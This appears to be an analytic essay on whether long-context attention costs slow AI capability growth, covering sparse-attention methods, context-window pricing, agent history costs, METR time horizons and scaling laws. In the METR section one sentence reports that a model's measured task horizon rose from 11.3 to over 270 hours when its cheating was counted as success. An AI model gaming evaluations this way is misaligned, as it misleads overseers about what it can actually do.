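By 2026 sparse attention was common among the Chinese open-weight models, and Kubicek and colleagues list refinements to it. DeepSeek-V4, Qwen's newer method and Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash all compress every four keys into one before scoring them, and DeepSeek-V4.1 also reuses one layer's selection in the layers that follow. MiniMax now has its own sparse method, which selects 16 blocks of 128 tokens. Each refinement divides the indexer's work by a constant but doesn't change how that work grows with input length, and on very long inputs the indexer takes up nearly all the time. When Kubicek and colleagues timed one attention layer of GLM-5.3-Flash at ten million tokens, the indexer's search for the right keys took 98% of the time spent reading the prompt. If the indexer had taken no time, the layer would have been 58 times as fast.

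MiniMax's return to sparse attention weakens the evidence from M2. In 2025 the company objected to particular methods and immature software, and both had changed a year later.

### Searching a tree instead of a list

Two papers from October 2026 propose organizing the earlier keys into a tree to avoid the indexer's quadratic running time. Zyphra, an AI company, calls its version ZHA. ZHA divides the earlier keys into chunks of, say, four and summarizes each chunk. It then summarizes each group of four summaries, and so on, so that a node six levels up stands for 4,096 tokens. For each new query, ZHA scores the top nodes and keeps the smallest set that seems to hold, for example, 95% of the attention. It then scores only those nodes' children, and repeats this down the tree. At the bottom, it runs ordinary attention on the keys it has reached.

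ZHA summarizes each chunk with up to 16 weighted averages of its keys. Each summary uses the weights that one learned "reference query" would give those keys, and a new query uses whichever summary gives it the highest score. The reference queries are the only new parameters, so Lufkin and colleagues could add ZHA to existing models without changing the original weights.

With chunks of size C and L levels, the number of comparisons for one new token is roughly

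n/C^L + C·(S₁ + S₂ + … + S_L),

where S with a subscript is the number of nodes the query keeps at that level. (With several reference queries, each summary counts several times.) The first term still grows in proportion to n, so the tree has to get deeper as the text gets longer. The other terms depend on the text. In answers to math problems between 16,000 and 64,000 tokens long, Lufkin and colleagues found that the number of nodes kept grew more slowly than the text at every level.

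Lufkin and colleagues converted Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and tested it on contexts of up to 256,000 tokens. With six levels, it scored 93.3% on RULER against 96.0% for the original, while reading between 1% and 6% of the stored keys. On reasoning and coding tests, the difference was within the noise. It also beat MiniMax's method by 12.7 points on LongBench v2, a test of long-document understanding. That comparison is a little unfair to MiniMax, whose own recipe trains the whole model after the indexer, a step they left out. A second model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, lost more on retrieval.

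The speeds reported for ZHA are projections, because Zyphra hasn't released optimized programs for it. Lufkin and colleagues modeled a chip on which each stage takes as long as the slowest of its arithmetic, its memory traffic and the scheduling of its parallel blocks, and they added a launch delay for each level. The model predicts that ZHA generates tokens faster than full attention when the context is longer than 48,000 tokens, and faster than MiniMax's method when it is longer than 480,000. At a billion tokens, the predicted speedup over full attention is about 400. The two comparisons with full attention imply that ZHA's time per token grows roughly as n^0.4, where n is the context length.

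Accuracy would probably not hold up at a billion tokens. If a query keeps 75% of the attention at each level, as in the version behind those projections, it keeps about 0.75⁵, or 24%, after the five levels used at that length. The accuracy tests of that version used two levels. Lufkin and colleagues acknowledge that if the share kept per level stays fixed, the model sees less of what matters as the tree deepens. If the share rises toward 100% to compensate, the query opens nearly every node at the upper levels and the cost becomes quadratic again. ZHA stays subquadratic and accurate only if the share of a text that matters keeps falling fast enough as texts get longer, and they have measured that share up to 256,000 tokens.

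Latent Sparse Attention (LSA), from the London company Prefrontal AI and ETH Zurich, groups keys by similarity rather than position. An average represents a cluster of similar keys better than a block of consecutive keys, which can mix one relevant key with many irrelevant ones. LSA shortens each key to 64 numbers, merges neighbors in fours, and clusters the results into buckets of about eight keys. For each query, it scores the average of each bucket and attends to about 4,096 keys from the best buckets, along with the latest 512.

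Kubicek and colleagues built a "flat" version, which scores every bucket, and a "tree" version, which searches a hierarchy of buckets. The tree version's indexer takes on the order of n log n steps to read a prompt of n tokens. The flat version, which produced the measured speedups, is quadratic but has a smaller constant factor than its predecessors.

| Method | Speedup | Compared with | Length in tokens | Basis |
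|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSA, flat | 22.7× reading, 4.6× writing | GLM-5.3-Flash's sparse attention, one layer | 10 million | measured |
| LSA, flat | 72.4× reading, 42.5× writing | full attention in Qwen3.8-27B, one layer | 10 million | measured |
| LSA, tree | more than 90× reading | GLM-5.3-Flash's sparse attention, one layer | 100 million | projected |
| ZHA | 52–58× writing | MiniMax's sparse attention, one layer | 1 billion | projected |
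| ZHA | 373–417× writing | full attention, one layer | 1 billion | projected |

Whole models speed up much less than their attention layers do, since the other layers are no faster. With full attention, Qwen3.8-27B needed 76 minutes on eight H200 chips to read ten million tokens and begin its answer. Flat LSA cut that to 8.3 minutes, and an ordinary block-based sparse method, which Kubicek and colleagues ran for comparison, cut it to 9.5. At one million tokens, the block-based method was faster than LSA, taking 28 seconds against 43. LSA had a larger advantage when writing at ten million tokens. It was 2.9 times as fast as full attention, while the block-based method was no faster than full attention.

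The tree version had not overtaken the flat one at reading prompts even at ten million tokens, the longest length tested. On GLM-5.3-Flash it was also less accurate at that length, scoring 55.8 on RULER against 66.8 for the flat version. Although the tree version has a lower growth rate, a quadratic method with a small constant is still the better choice at the lengths people can test.

### Subquadratic's models

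Subquadratic sells models called SubQ, which choose the tokens to attend to by content. The company says that the computation for both choosing and attending grows linearly with text length. *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (June 2026) reports that at a million tokens the method takes 64.5 times less computation than full attention, and that one attention layer runs 56 times as fast as FlashAttention-2, which is two generations older than the fastest version. Subquadratic built the model by replacing the attention in another developer's open-weight model and training it on about a trillion more tokens. The model found a single planted fact 98% of the time in texts of 12 million tokens. The company says that Appen, a data company, independently verified the benchmark results.

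Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) followed on 2 December. Savant accepts four million tokens and scores 92.6% on RULER at that length. On standard tests of science and coding, it falls between Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, which are mid-sized commercial models. By the company's count, each attention layer uses 575 times fewer operations than full attention at four million tokens.

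The waiting times are probably the most informative figures for Savant. It starts its answer after 10.28 seconds on a million tokens and after 45.00 seconds on four million. Four times the length takes 4.4 times as long, so the time grows as about n^1.07. With full attention, Qwen3.8-27B took 65 seconds on one million tokens and 4,582 seconds on ten million, which is growth of about n^1.85. The Savant numbers all come from the company, but anyone with access to the model can easily check them by timing it.

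If they hold up, premise 6 is false for contexts of a few million tokens. It already looks weak without them, because the sparse methods in DeepSeek's, Z.ai's and Zyphra's work come close to full attention on most tests run so far. The theorem by Haverbeck and colleagues still implies, if the OV conjecture is true, that every such method fails on some inputs. They extended it to programs that can spend any polynomial amount of time preparing the stored keys in advance. Even then, no fast search can always find the few keys that carry most of the attention. The hardest cases in practice may resemble these worst-case inputs. In the LSA tests, scores fell most on RULER tasks that required telling apart many near-identical facts or counting many words. Full attention also did badly on those tasks, so it's hard to say how much of the loss came from the search.

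None of these search methods reduces what the model has to store. Lufkin and colleagues tested whether the model could discard keys that got little attention, and found that as more queries arrived, the keys needed by at least one query grew to cover most of the cache. For a model with Mistral Medium 3.5's dimensions, a context of ten million tokens would need a cache of about 3.6 terabytes. The counting argument shows that this memory must grow with the length of the text if the model may need any part of it, but gives little indication of how large the memory has to be. Identifying a token takes about 17 bits, while Mistral Medium 3.5 stores 2.9 million bits for each one.

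## Whether the cost of long context slows capability growth

The memory and arithmetic that long inputs take up matter to a forecast of AI capabilities only if more capable systems need long inputs. Lee thinks they do. Models had been completing longer and longer tasks, with length defined as the time a task takes a person, and *Context rot* predicted that attention would get in the way. The prediction follows if four things are true:

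1. Tasks that take people longer require a model to keep more tokens in its context.
2. A context ten times as long takes about a hundred times the computing power.
3. Developers have no cheaper way to give the model the same information.
4. Money and hardware will not grow fast enough to pay for the difference.

Lee argued for the first two and came close to the third by writing that nobody had found a viable alternative to attention. On the fourth, Lee guessed that a context of 100 million tokens might be "stupendously expensive" to use. Lee was replying to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in July 2025 that nothing prevented a context of 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. Epoch AI sided with Amodei, listing cost as a bottleneck that could be overcome.

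Epoch's figures also show how uncertain the first step is, since a year of work could need tens of millions of tokens or more than ten billion, depending on what the agent has to keep. Someone who reads and thinks in words gets through about 100,000 tokens a day, or 35 million a year. An agent that records its screen twice a second, at 250 tokens per image, uses a million tokens in about half an hour and ten billion in eight months.

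### Context windows since 2020

GPT-3 accepted 2,048 tokens in 2020. In November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo accepted 128,000 and Claude 2.1 accepted 200,000, and a few months later Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted a million. Epoch's figure of 30-fold growth a year covers roughly that period.

Context windows then mostly stopped growing. In November 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed a window of one million tokens for Anthropic's best public model, and *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 1.05 million for OpenAI's. If windows had kept growing 30-fold a year since early 2024, these models would now accept more than ten billion tokens. Some models have had larger windows. Google offered two million tokens in 2024 before returning to one million, Meta advertised ten million for Llama 4 Scout in 2025, and Subquadratic's Savant accepts four million.

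Lee has been right so far about window sizes and Epoch's extrapolation has been badly wrong, although windows had already been flat for more than a year when both wrote. Cost is at least part of the reason windows have stayed flat. According to Epoch, Google had a ten-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro but did not release it because it was too expensive to run.

### What companies charge for long prompts

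Google charged twice as much per token for Gemini 1.5 Pro once a prompt passed 128,000 tokens. *Why AI language models choke on too much text* suggests that attention was probably the reason. Google kept a similar surcharge for Gemini 2.5 Pro but raised the threshold to 200,000 tokens. Anthropic doubled the input price above the same threshold when it first offered a million-token version of Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025. OpenAI charged no extra for long prompts to GPT-4.1.

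Pricing for long prompts still varied in November 2026. The price table in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) lists a standard input rate of $8 per million tokens for Fable 5.2 and no separate rate for long prompts. The article compares this with GPT-6 Astra's "short-context" rates, which implies that OpenAI charged more for long prompts.

None of these surcharges closely matches the growth in computation. With Mistral Medium 3.5's dimensions and full attention, a million-token prompt takes about five times as much computation per token as a 100,000-token prompt, but each surcharge is a single doubling of the price. Companies can also spread the cost of long prompts across customers. If few people send very long prompts, a flat rate is simpler and loses little money, so a missing surcharge is weak evidence that long prompts have become cheap to process.

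Prices are more useful as a rough ceiling on cost. At maximum speed, one H100 chip would need about 40 minutes to do the arithmetic for reading a million tokens with a model of Mistral's dimensions. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that costs about $1.70, well below the $8 price. At ten million tokens, the arithmetic takes about 61 hours and costs about $150, while the same rate per token would bring in $80. Cost and revenue are equal at about five million tokens, or about 2.5 million if the chip reaches only half its maximum speed. Fable's real dimensions are not public and Anthropic may not use full attention, so these numbers could easily be off by several times. Still, they suggest that a company can sell a one-million-token window at a flat price without any new algorithm, but would struggle to do so at ten million.

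### An agent that re-reads its history

Most of the tokens that models read today probably come from agents, which work in turns. On each turn the agent runs a command or opens a file, adds the result to its history, and sends the whole history back to the model. If each turn adds k tokens, turn number t reads k·t tokens, and T turns read

k(1 + 2 + … + T) = kT(T + 1)/2.

If each turn adds 2,000 new tokens, the model reads 10.1 million tokens over 100 turns, of which 200,000 are new and 9.9 million are repeats. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* shows the same imbalance in real use. On the company's benchmarks, Fable 5.2 read 28.3 billion tokens and wrote 275 million, about 100 read for each one written.

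Processing the repeats from scratch would be very expensive, but the company can avoid this by keeping the KV cache from the previous turn. In this example, the cache cuts the attention arithmetic by a factor of about 34 and the rest of the arithmetic by a factor of about 50. Companies pass on much of the saving. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the 10.1 million tokens cost as much as 1.19 million at full price. Discounts are now deeper. GPT-6.2 Astra's cached price is a twentieth of its normal price, and Fable 5.2's is a fortieth, at $0.20 per million tokens. Anthropic charges $10 per million instead of $8 for tokens that it stores for the first time.

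A second remedy is for the agent to replace its history with a 2,000-token summary every 50 turns. The agent then reads about 2.55 million tokens in each block of 50 turns, plus a little for writing and carrying the summary, however many blocks came before. The total grows in proportion to T instead of T². The table gives the cost of reading under each arrangement, at Fable 5.2's prices except in the "tenth" column, and excludes the cost of the model's output.

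| Turns | Tokens read without summaries | No cache | Cached tokens at a tenth of $8 | Fable 5.2's cache prices | The same, with a summary every 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.1 million | $81 | $9.50 | $4 | $3 |
| 1,000 | 1 billion | $8,008 | $815 | $220 | $31 |

Caching delays the point at which the quadratic term matters, but doesn't remove the term on its own. At Fable's prices, re-reading doesn't cost as much as the new tokens until turn 101, compared with turn 3 if there were no discount.

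The cost of re-reading is also small next to the value of the work. If a week of a software engineer's time costs an employer $4,000, an agent that pays Fable's cache prices and never summarizes its history would have to run for about 4,400 turns before re-reading cost that much. By then its history would be nearly nine million tokens long, far more than its context window can hold. For agents of this kind, the size of the window is therefore a tighter limit than the cost of re-reading.

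### Summaries, search and subagents

Summaries lose information, and Lee suspected that such techniques could only mitigate the problem. Epoch concedes that a text summary is a poor way to store tacit knowledge, the kind people pick up by doing a job. A programmer who returns to a project with only a page of notes will repeat some old mistakes. But how much the loss matters depends on what the summary leaves out, and an agent can usually keep the originals on disk.

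Search is a natural complement to summaries. Lee compares attention to a database with no index, where a program has to scan every record to find one. An agent that searches its own files is using something like an index outside the model. It reads only the few thousand tokens that the search returns, so most of the stored material never enters the context. This works well when the agent knows what to look for, but badly when the relevant fact shares no words with the question or when the agent has no reason to suspect that the fact exists.

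Developers can also split the work among several agents. If ten agents each take ten of the 100 turns, they read 1.1 million tokens in total instead of 10.1 million, because each re-reads only its own short history. A coordinator has to read their reports, which adds a little. R&D World reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 on a coding benchmark as a single model and 91.9 in a mode that hands parts of the job to subagents. The gain is small and may come from extra computation, but splitting the work didn't lower the score.

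Some tasks can't be split into independent parts. For example, fixing a bug that appears only after three earlier fixes requires an agent that knows about all three. If step 3 of Lee's argument holds for any tasks, it holds for tasks like this.

### Accuracy on long inputs

Lee's other argument was that models get worse as their context fills up. Greg Kamradt ran the first popular test of this in November 2023. He took a long document, hid a sentence in it about the best thing to do in San Francisco, and asked models to report it. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1 did worse as the document grew, especially when the sentence was near the middle. Claude 3 did much better a few months later. But the question repeated most of the sentence's words, so a model could succeed by matching them.

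Researchers at Adobe removed that shortcut in February 2025. Their hidden sentence might say that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question would ask which character had been to Dresden, so the model has to know where the opera house is. When the prompt was lengthened from a short one to 32,000 tokens, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 88% to 30%, Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 94% to 48%, and that of Llama 4 Scout, which Meta advertised with a ten-million-token window, from 82% to 22%. Scores fell further when the question named Saxony, the state that contains Dresden, because that takes another step of reasoning.

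The startup Chroma published a broader study of 18 models in July 2025, which popularized the term "context rot". The study varied one thing at a time. Accuracy fell faster with length when the question was worded less like the hidden sentence, and when the document contained similar but wrong sentences. Oddly, models did better when the researchers shuffled the document's sentences. In a test of memory for past chats, models answered more accurately from an extract of about 300 tokens than from the full history of about 113,000. When asked to copy a string of one repeated word with a single different word in it, models made more mistakes on longer strings, even though copying involves no reasoning.

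Later models are better at this. Epoch found in June 2025 that the longest input on which the best models still scored 80% on two long-context tests had grown more than 250-fold in nine months. In the experiments with tree-structured attention, an ordinary model from 2026 scored 96% on the RULER tests with contexts of up to 256,000 tokens. These tests differ from Adobe's and mostly ask models to find things, so the scores don't show that the problem has gone away for harder work. Epoch gives the example of Vending-Bench, where models running a simulated vending machine business sometimes behaved erratically and lost large sums well before their context windows were full.

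Cost and accuracy are hard to separate because the same methods improve both. An agent that works from a summary, or a subagent that sees only its own part of a job, reads fewer tokens and is also less distracted. Developers would therefore have adopted these methods to improve quality even if long contexts were free, and the flat window sizes since 2024 may reflect weak demand as much as high cost. Cost can also affect accuracy. Epoch suggests that training models on long tasks from start to finish helps keep them coherent, but this training uses a lot of long-context computation. If a company can't afford it, the effect would show up as lower accuracy.

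### The length of tasks that models finish

The best evidence on whether the cost of long context has slowed progress comes from METR, a nonprofit research institute in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced a measure called the 50% time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks, fits a curve to the model's success rate against human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon would succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The model usually works several times faster than the expert.

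The table lists these horizons beside the models' context windows. The three oldest horizons are from Wikipedia's *METR* article, and the GPT-5 horizon is from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The Opus 4.6 horizon is an estimate by METR researcher Ajeya Cotra in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Year | Context window (tokens) | 50% time horizon |
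|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1,024 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 2,048 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 8,192 | 4–5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 400,000 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 1 million | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about 1 million | about a work week |

The last row relies on METR's newest measurements, from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that they put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. METR's original estimate was seven months, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a later fit for models since 2023 of about 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158. The trend had therefore not slowed by November 2026.

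Context windows and time horizons rose together until GPT-5, as Lee's first step would lead us to expect, but this is weak evidence because many things rose between 2019 and 2025. Since then, time horizons have grown about 17-fold, while context windows have grown less than threefold.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. If the context had to grow in proportion to the task and computation grew with the square of the context, the computing power per task would have had to rise a hundredfold in a year. No one's hardware grows that fast, so at least one of the first three steps in Lee's argument has failed for the tasks that METR uses. The first and third look like the weakest. By Epoch's estimate of 100,000 tokens a day, five days of a person's reading and thinking come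 to half a million tokens, which fits in today's context windows, and agents can use summaries and search for the rest.

METR's numbers also have serious problems, particularly for long tasks. METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its previous set of tasks, and the human times in the new set are mostly estimates. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted it as success.

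The growth rate of AI time horizons seems more robust than their absolute levels. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. If that pattern extends to longer tasks, steady doubling since 2025 is more impressive than steady doubling was in 2023, which is the opposite of what a cost barrier would produce.

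A better objection is that METR chose tasks that need little context. It designs them so that a new hire with no knowledge of the project could do them, whereas most real work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with the code. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their own staff assign to models. At 80% success, the horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, according to Faisal. Naam found that extrapolations from METR's chart gave horizons 33 and 41 times as long, and that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than they predicted.

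Missing context could explain part of that gap, but the cost of context probably doesn't. Loading a million tokens of background into Fable and caching them costs $10, and each later read from the cache costs 20 cents, which is cheap for a company that employs AI researchers. But the model may not use the background well, and nobody may have written it down. Naam's explanation is that real work is messier than benchmarks. Results on METR's new tasks fit that explanation. Models did worst where success is a matter of judgment, such as designing an evaluation that METR's staff would want to use, and those tasks aren't especially long.

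METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) bears on the question more directly because METR saw the company's internal evidence. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

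The compute needed for long context therefore seems unlikely to have slowed the measured growth by much so far. Growth might still have been faster if long contexts took no extra compute, since that would have allowed more training on long tasks. No published measurement can rule that out.

### What a slowdown would look like

The argument can first be properly tested when the history of a typical task no longer fits in the context window. At METR's latest doubling time, horizons would grow from a week to a month by about the summer of 2027. Epoch estimates that a month of work is around two million tokens of text, and agents that read long program logs could need several times that. If windows are still about a million tokens by then and horizons have kept doubling on schedule, summaries and search are good enough, and Lee's first or third step is wrong for month-long work too.

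Slower doubling wouldn't be enough to show that Lee is right, because there are other reasons to expect it. *METR Time Horizons* predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027 because reinforcement learning, which trains models on the results of their own attempts, would by then take up a sizable share of compute and could no longer expand as quickly. Epoch quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who worries that if a model has to think for weeks before anyone knows whether a new method worked, research will slow down however cheap each token is.

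If the cost of context were slowing progress, we would see more specific signs. Among tasks that take people equally long, models would fail more often on those that need more material in view at once, and they would do better with a larger budget for reading. Companies would bring back steep surcharges for long prompts. Models with attention that takes less compute would lose to other models on short tasks but beat them on long ones. Subquadratic's Savant, which ranks among mid-sized models on standard tests, would be an obvious model to check, and anyone could run the comparison. There is perhaps a 15% chance that evidence of this kind will make context cost the leading explanation for a slowdown by the end of 2027. Poor accuracy on long inputs is a more likely cause.

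## Compute requirements that grow as a power of the target

Attention's compute grows quadratically with sequence length, which is slow compared with the growth rates researchers have measured for training. By one estimate, halving an image-recognition system's error takes about 500 times the compute, and by another, halving a language model's prediction error takes a million times. These estimates are the best support for premise 7, that money, hardware and efficiency won't grow fast enough to support the larger sizes.

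Researchers estimated these power laws by plotting the error of many systems against the compute used to train them and fitting a line. The fitted exponent describes only what some methods achieved over the measured range, so the power laws are not lower bounds on the compute required. A new method can shift the line or change its slope.

### A forecast for image recognition

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, collected 1,058 papers on tasks such as recognizing images and translating text. Theory led them to expect compute to rise steeply as performance improves. If a network needs more parameters (learned numbers) than training examples, its parameters must grow at least in proportion to the number of examples, n. Training compute is proportional to the product of the two, so it grows at least as n². Statistical error falls at best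 as 1/√n, so compute grows at least as the fourth power of the factor by which error is reduced. Halving the error therefore takes at least four times the examples and 16 times the compute.

The measured growth was faster. On ImageNet, a standard test of labeling photographs, a straight line fitted to the logarithm of error against the logarithm of compute had a slope of −0.11, so compute grows as the ninth power of the improvement (95% confidence interval 7 to 13.9). This estimate used the number of operations in one pass through the network. Few papers on other tasks reported that number, so Thompson and colleagues also estimated compute by multiplying the number of processors by their speed and the training time. On that measure the exponent was about 14 for ImageNet, 7.7 for question answering, and around 50 for the other three tasks.

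They then extended the lines to lower error rates. An exponential curve fitted the data about as well as a power law, so they projected both.

| Task | Error in 2020 | Target | Operations (power law) | Cost (power law) | Cost (exponential) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 11.5% | 5% | 10²⁸ | $100 billion | $10¹⁹ |
| ImageNet | 11.5% | 1% | 10³⁷ | $10²⁰ | $10¹¹² |
| Object detection | 46.7% | 30% | 10³² | $10¹⁵ | $10²¹ |
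| Question answering | 4.6% | 2% | 10²⁴ | $10 million | $10¹⁵ |

Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay these bills. They concluded that progress would stall unless researchers found much more efficient methods. *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2021) projected that if the gains of recent years continued, the ImageNet error would fall to 5% by 2025, but training that system would cost $100 billion and emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month.

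The published records did stay above 5% error through 2025. In 2022 Google's CoCa model reached 9.0% after about five days of training on 2,048 chips. That is roughly four times the compute used for the 2019 system at 11.5%, measured as processors times peak speed times training time. The fitted exponents of 9 and 14 predicted increases of about 9 and 31 times. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that improvement took less compute than the fitted line predicted.

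The 5% target was also strange. A 2021 audit estimated that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's test set are wrong, so a system that recognized every photograph correctly could still miss the target. For translation, Thompson and colleagues defined error as the shortfall from a perfect BLEU score. Their 10% target would require nearly the same wording as a reference translation, which even a good human translator wouldn't produce. A power law has no error floor, so it gives compute requirements even for reductions in measured error that wouldn't be real improvements.

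The $100 billion figure depends heavily on the exponent. Going from 11.5% to 5% is an improvement by a factor of 2.3. With the exponent of 14 behind the projection, that takes about 100,000 times the compute. With the exponent of 9, which the 2021 article emphasized, it takes 1,800 times, or about 2 × 10²⁶ operations and $2 billion. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The lower estimate was therefore within a company's reach in 2025, while the higher one is 20 times the compute of the largest known training run.

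Even the higher figure, 10²⁸ operations, now looks more attainable. Epoch estimates that the Anthropic–Amazon data center in New Carlisle has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At peak speed it would perform 10²⁸ operations in about five and a half months, which would cost around $7 billion at $2.50 per chip-hour. Nobody will spend that much on labeling photographs, but companies do spend sums of that size on systems that customers want.

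The forecast mainly missed how much AI companies would spend on compute. In 2021 Thompson and colleagues cited the $4 million cost of GPT-3 as an early sign of trouble, because OpenAI had found a mistake in the model and judged it too expensive to retrain. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026. Deep learning did need far more compute, as Thompson and colleagues predicted, but this did not stop it as soon as they expected.

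### Scaling laws for language models

A scaling law is a measured power-law relation between a model's error and its compute, data or size. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, established the best-known ones, with some trends holding across more than seven orders of magnitude. They measured error as "loss". For each token in a test text, one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and computes its negative natural logarithm. The loss is the average of these numbers. Their law for compute is approximately

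L = (C₀ / C)^0.05,

where L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. To halve L, C must grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million.

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, argues that the scaling laws describe terrible scaling. The compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, defined as one divided by the loss. The power is about 11 for data and 13 for the number of parameters. Computer scientists rarely see powers above 3 in practice, and Ord writes that they would seldom call a problem with such large exponents tractable. He thinks the laws were exciting in 2020 because companies had been spending so little on training that they could raise spending thousands of times over.

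The constants in Kaplan's paper were soon revised. Kaplan and colleagues had advised training very large models on relatively little data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), for which a DeepMind team trained more than 400 models, instead recommends doubling the data whenever the model's size doubles. To test this, the team trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same compute as their earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher. Chinchilla saw four times as much data and beat Gopher on a large range of tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces Kaplan's advice to the mistake of extrapolating from the early stages of training instead of from finished runs.

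The DeepMind team also fitted a different formula, with N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, since nobody can predict every next word. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. For Chinchilla, which was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Increasing N and D tenfold each takes 100 times the compute and lowers the loss to 1.81.

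Under this formula, the loss cannot be halved from 1.94, because the result would be below the floor. Ord points out that this makes Chinchilla's curve worse than a power law. But a hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the part of the loss above the floor, from 0.25 to 0.12. The same kind of evidence can therefore imply that halving the loss takes a hundred times the compute, takes a million times the compute, or is impossible, depending on the formula and on which part of the loss is being halved.

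Researchers can't yet determine the exponent from theory. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) reports that theoretical work usually predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1 for the effect of data, while the real ones had to be measured. Better network designs lowered the curve without making it steeper, which fits Ord's pessimism. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, gave the first theory that predicts exponents for real language models, but only where data is the limit. The exponent can also change with the training data. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that exponents shifted steadily when they trained models on text from increasingly simple language models. Developers choose their training data, so they may have some control over the exponent.

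### Loss and usefulness

Halving the loss from 6 to 3 raises the probability that the model typically gives the right token from about 1 in 400 to about 1 in 20. A million times the compute therefore made the right token about 20 times as likely. That is still a small gain for that much compute, but "half the error" understates it.

Loss also leaves out things that users notice. Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, point out that it ignores how the right token ranks against the wrong ones. Suppose two models each give the right token a 40% chance. The first spreads the remaining 60% over hundreds of tokens, and the second puts 45% on a single wrong token. Their losses are equal, but if each outputs its most likely token, only the first is correct.

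Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, found that while overall loss can follow a smooth power law, scores on individual tasks may improve, level off or get worse with scale. They trained a neural network to predict task scores directly from earlier scores. Its predictions were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points across 66 tasks, compared with 3.6 for a standard formula. The mismatch between loss and task scores weakens optimistic uses of scaling laws as much as pessimistic ones.

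Some results are valuable only past a threshold. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply on LessWrong, grants that slow returns probably matter for everyday use but doubts that they matter if a $100,000 query can solve a research problem that a $100 query can't. One example from autumn 2026 is the Claude session that led to the refutation of the 3SUM conjecture. It produced 16 million tokens, which would cost $800 at $50 per million, excluding the cost of training the model and of any failed attempts. Ord concedes in the essay that real-world impact may scale much better than the technical measures, and that financial returns might even grow faster than costs.

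### Efficiency gains and the constant

Ord's essay cites estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs rose about fourfold a year, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Together these increased "effective compute" twelvefold a year. Thompson and colleagues had found slower progress in image recognition, where three years of better algorithms had the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute, or 2.2-fold a year.

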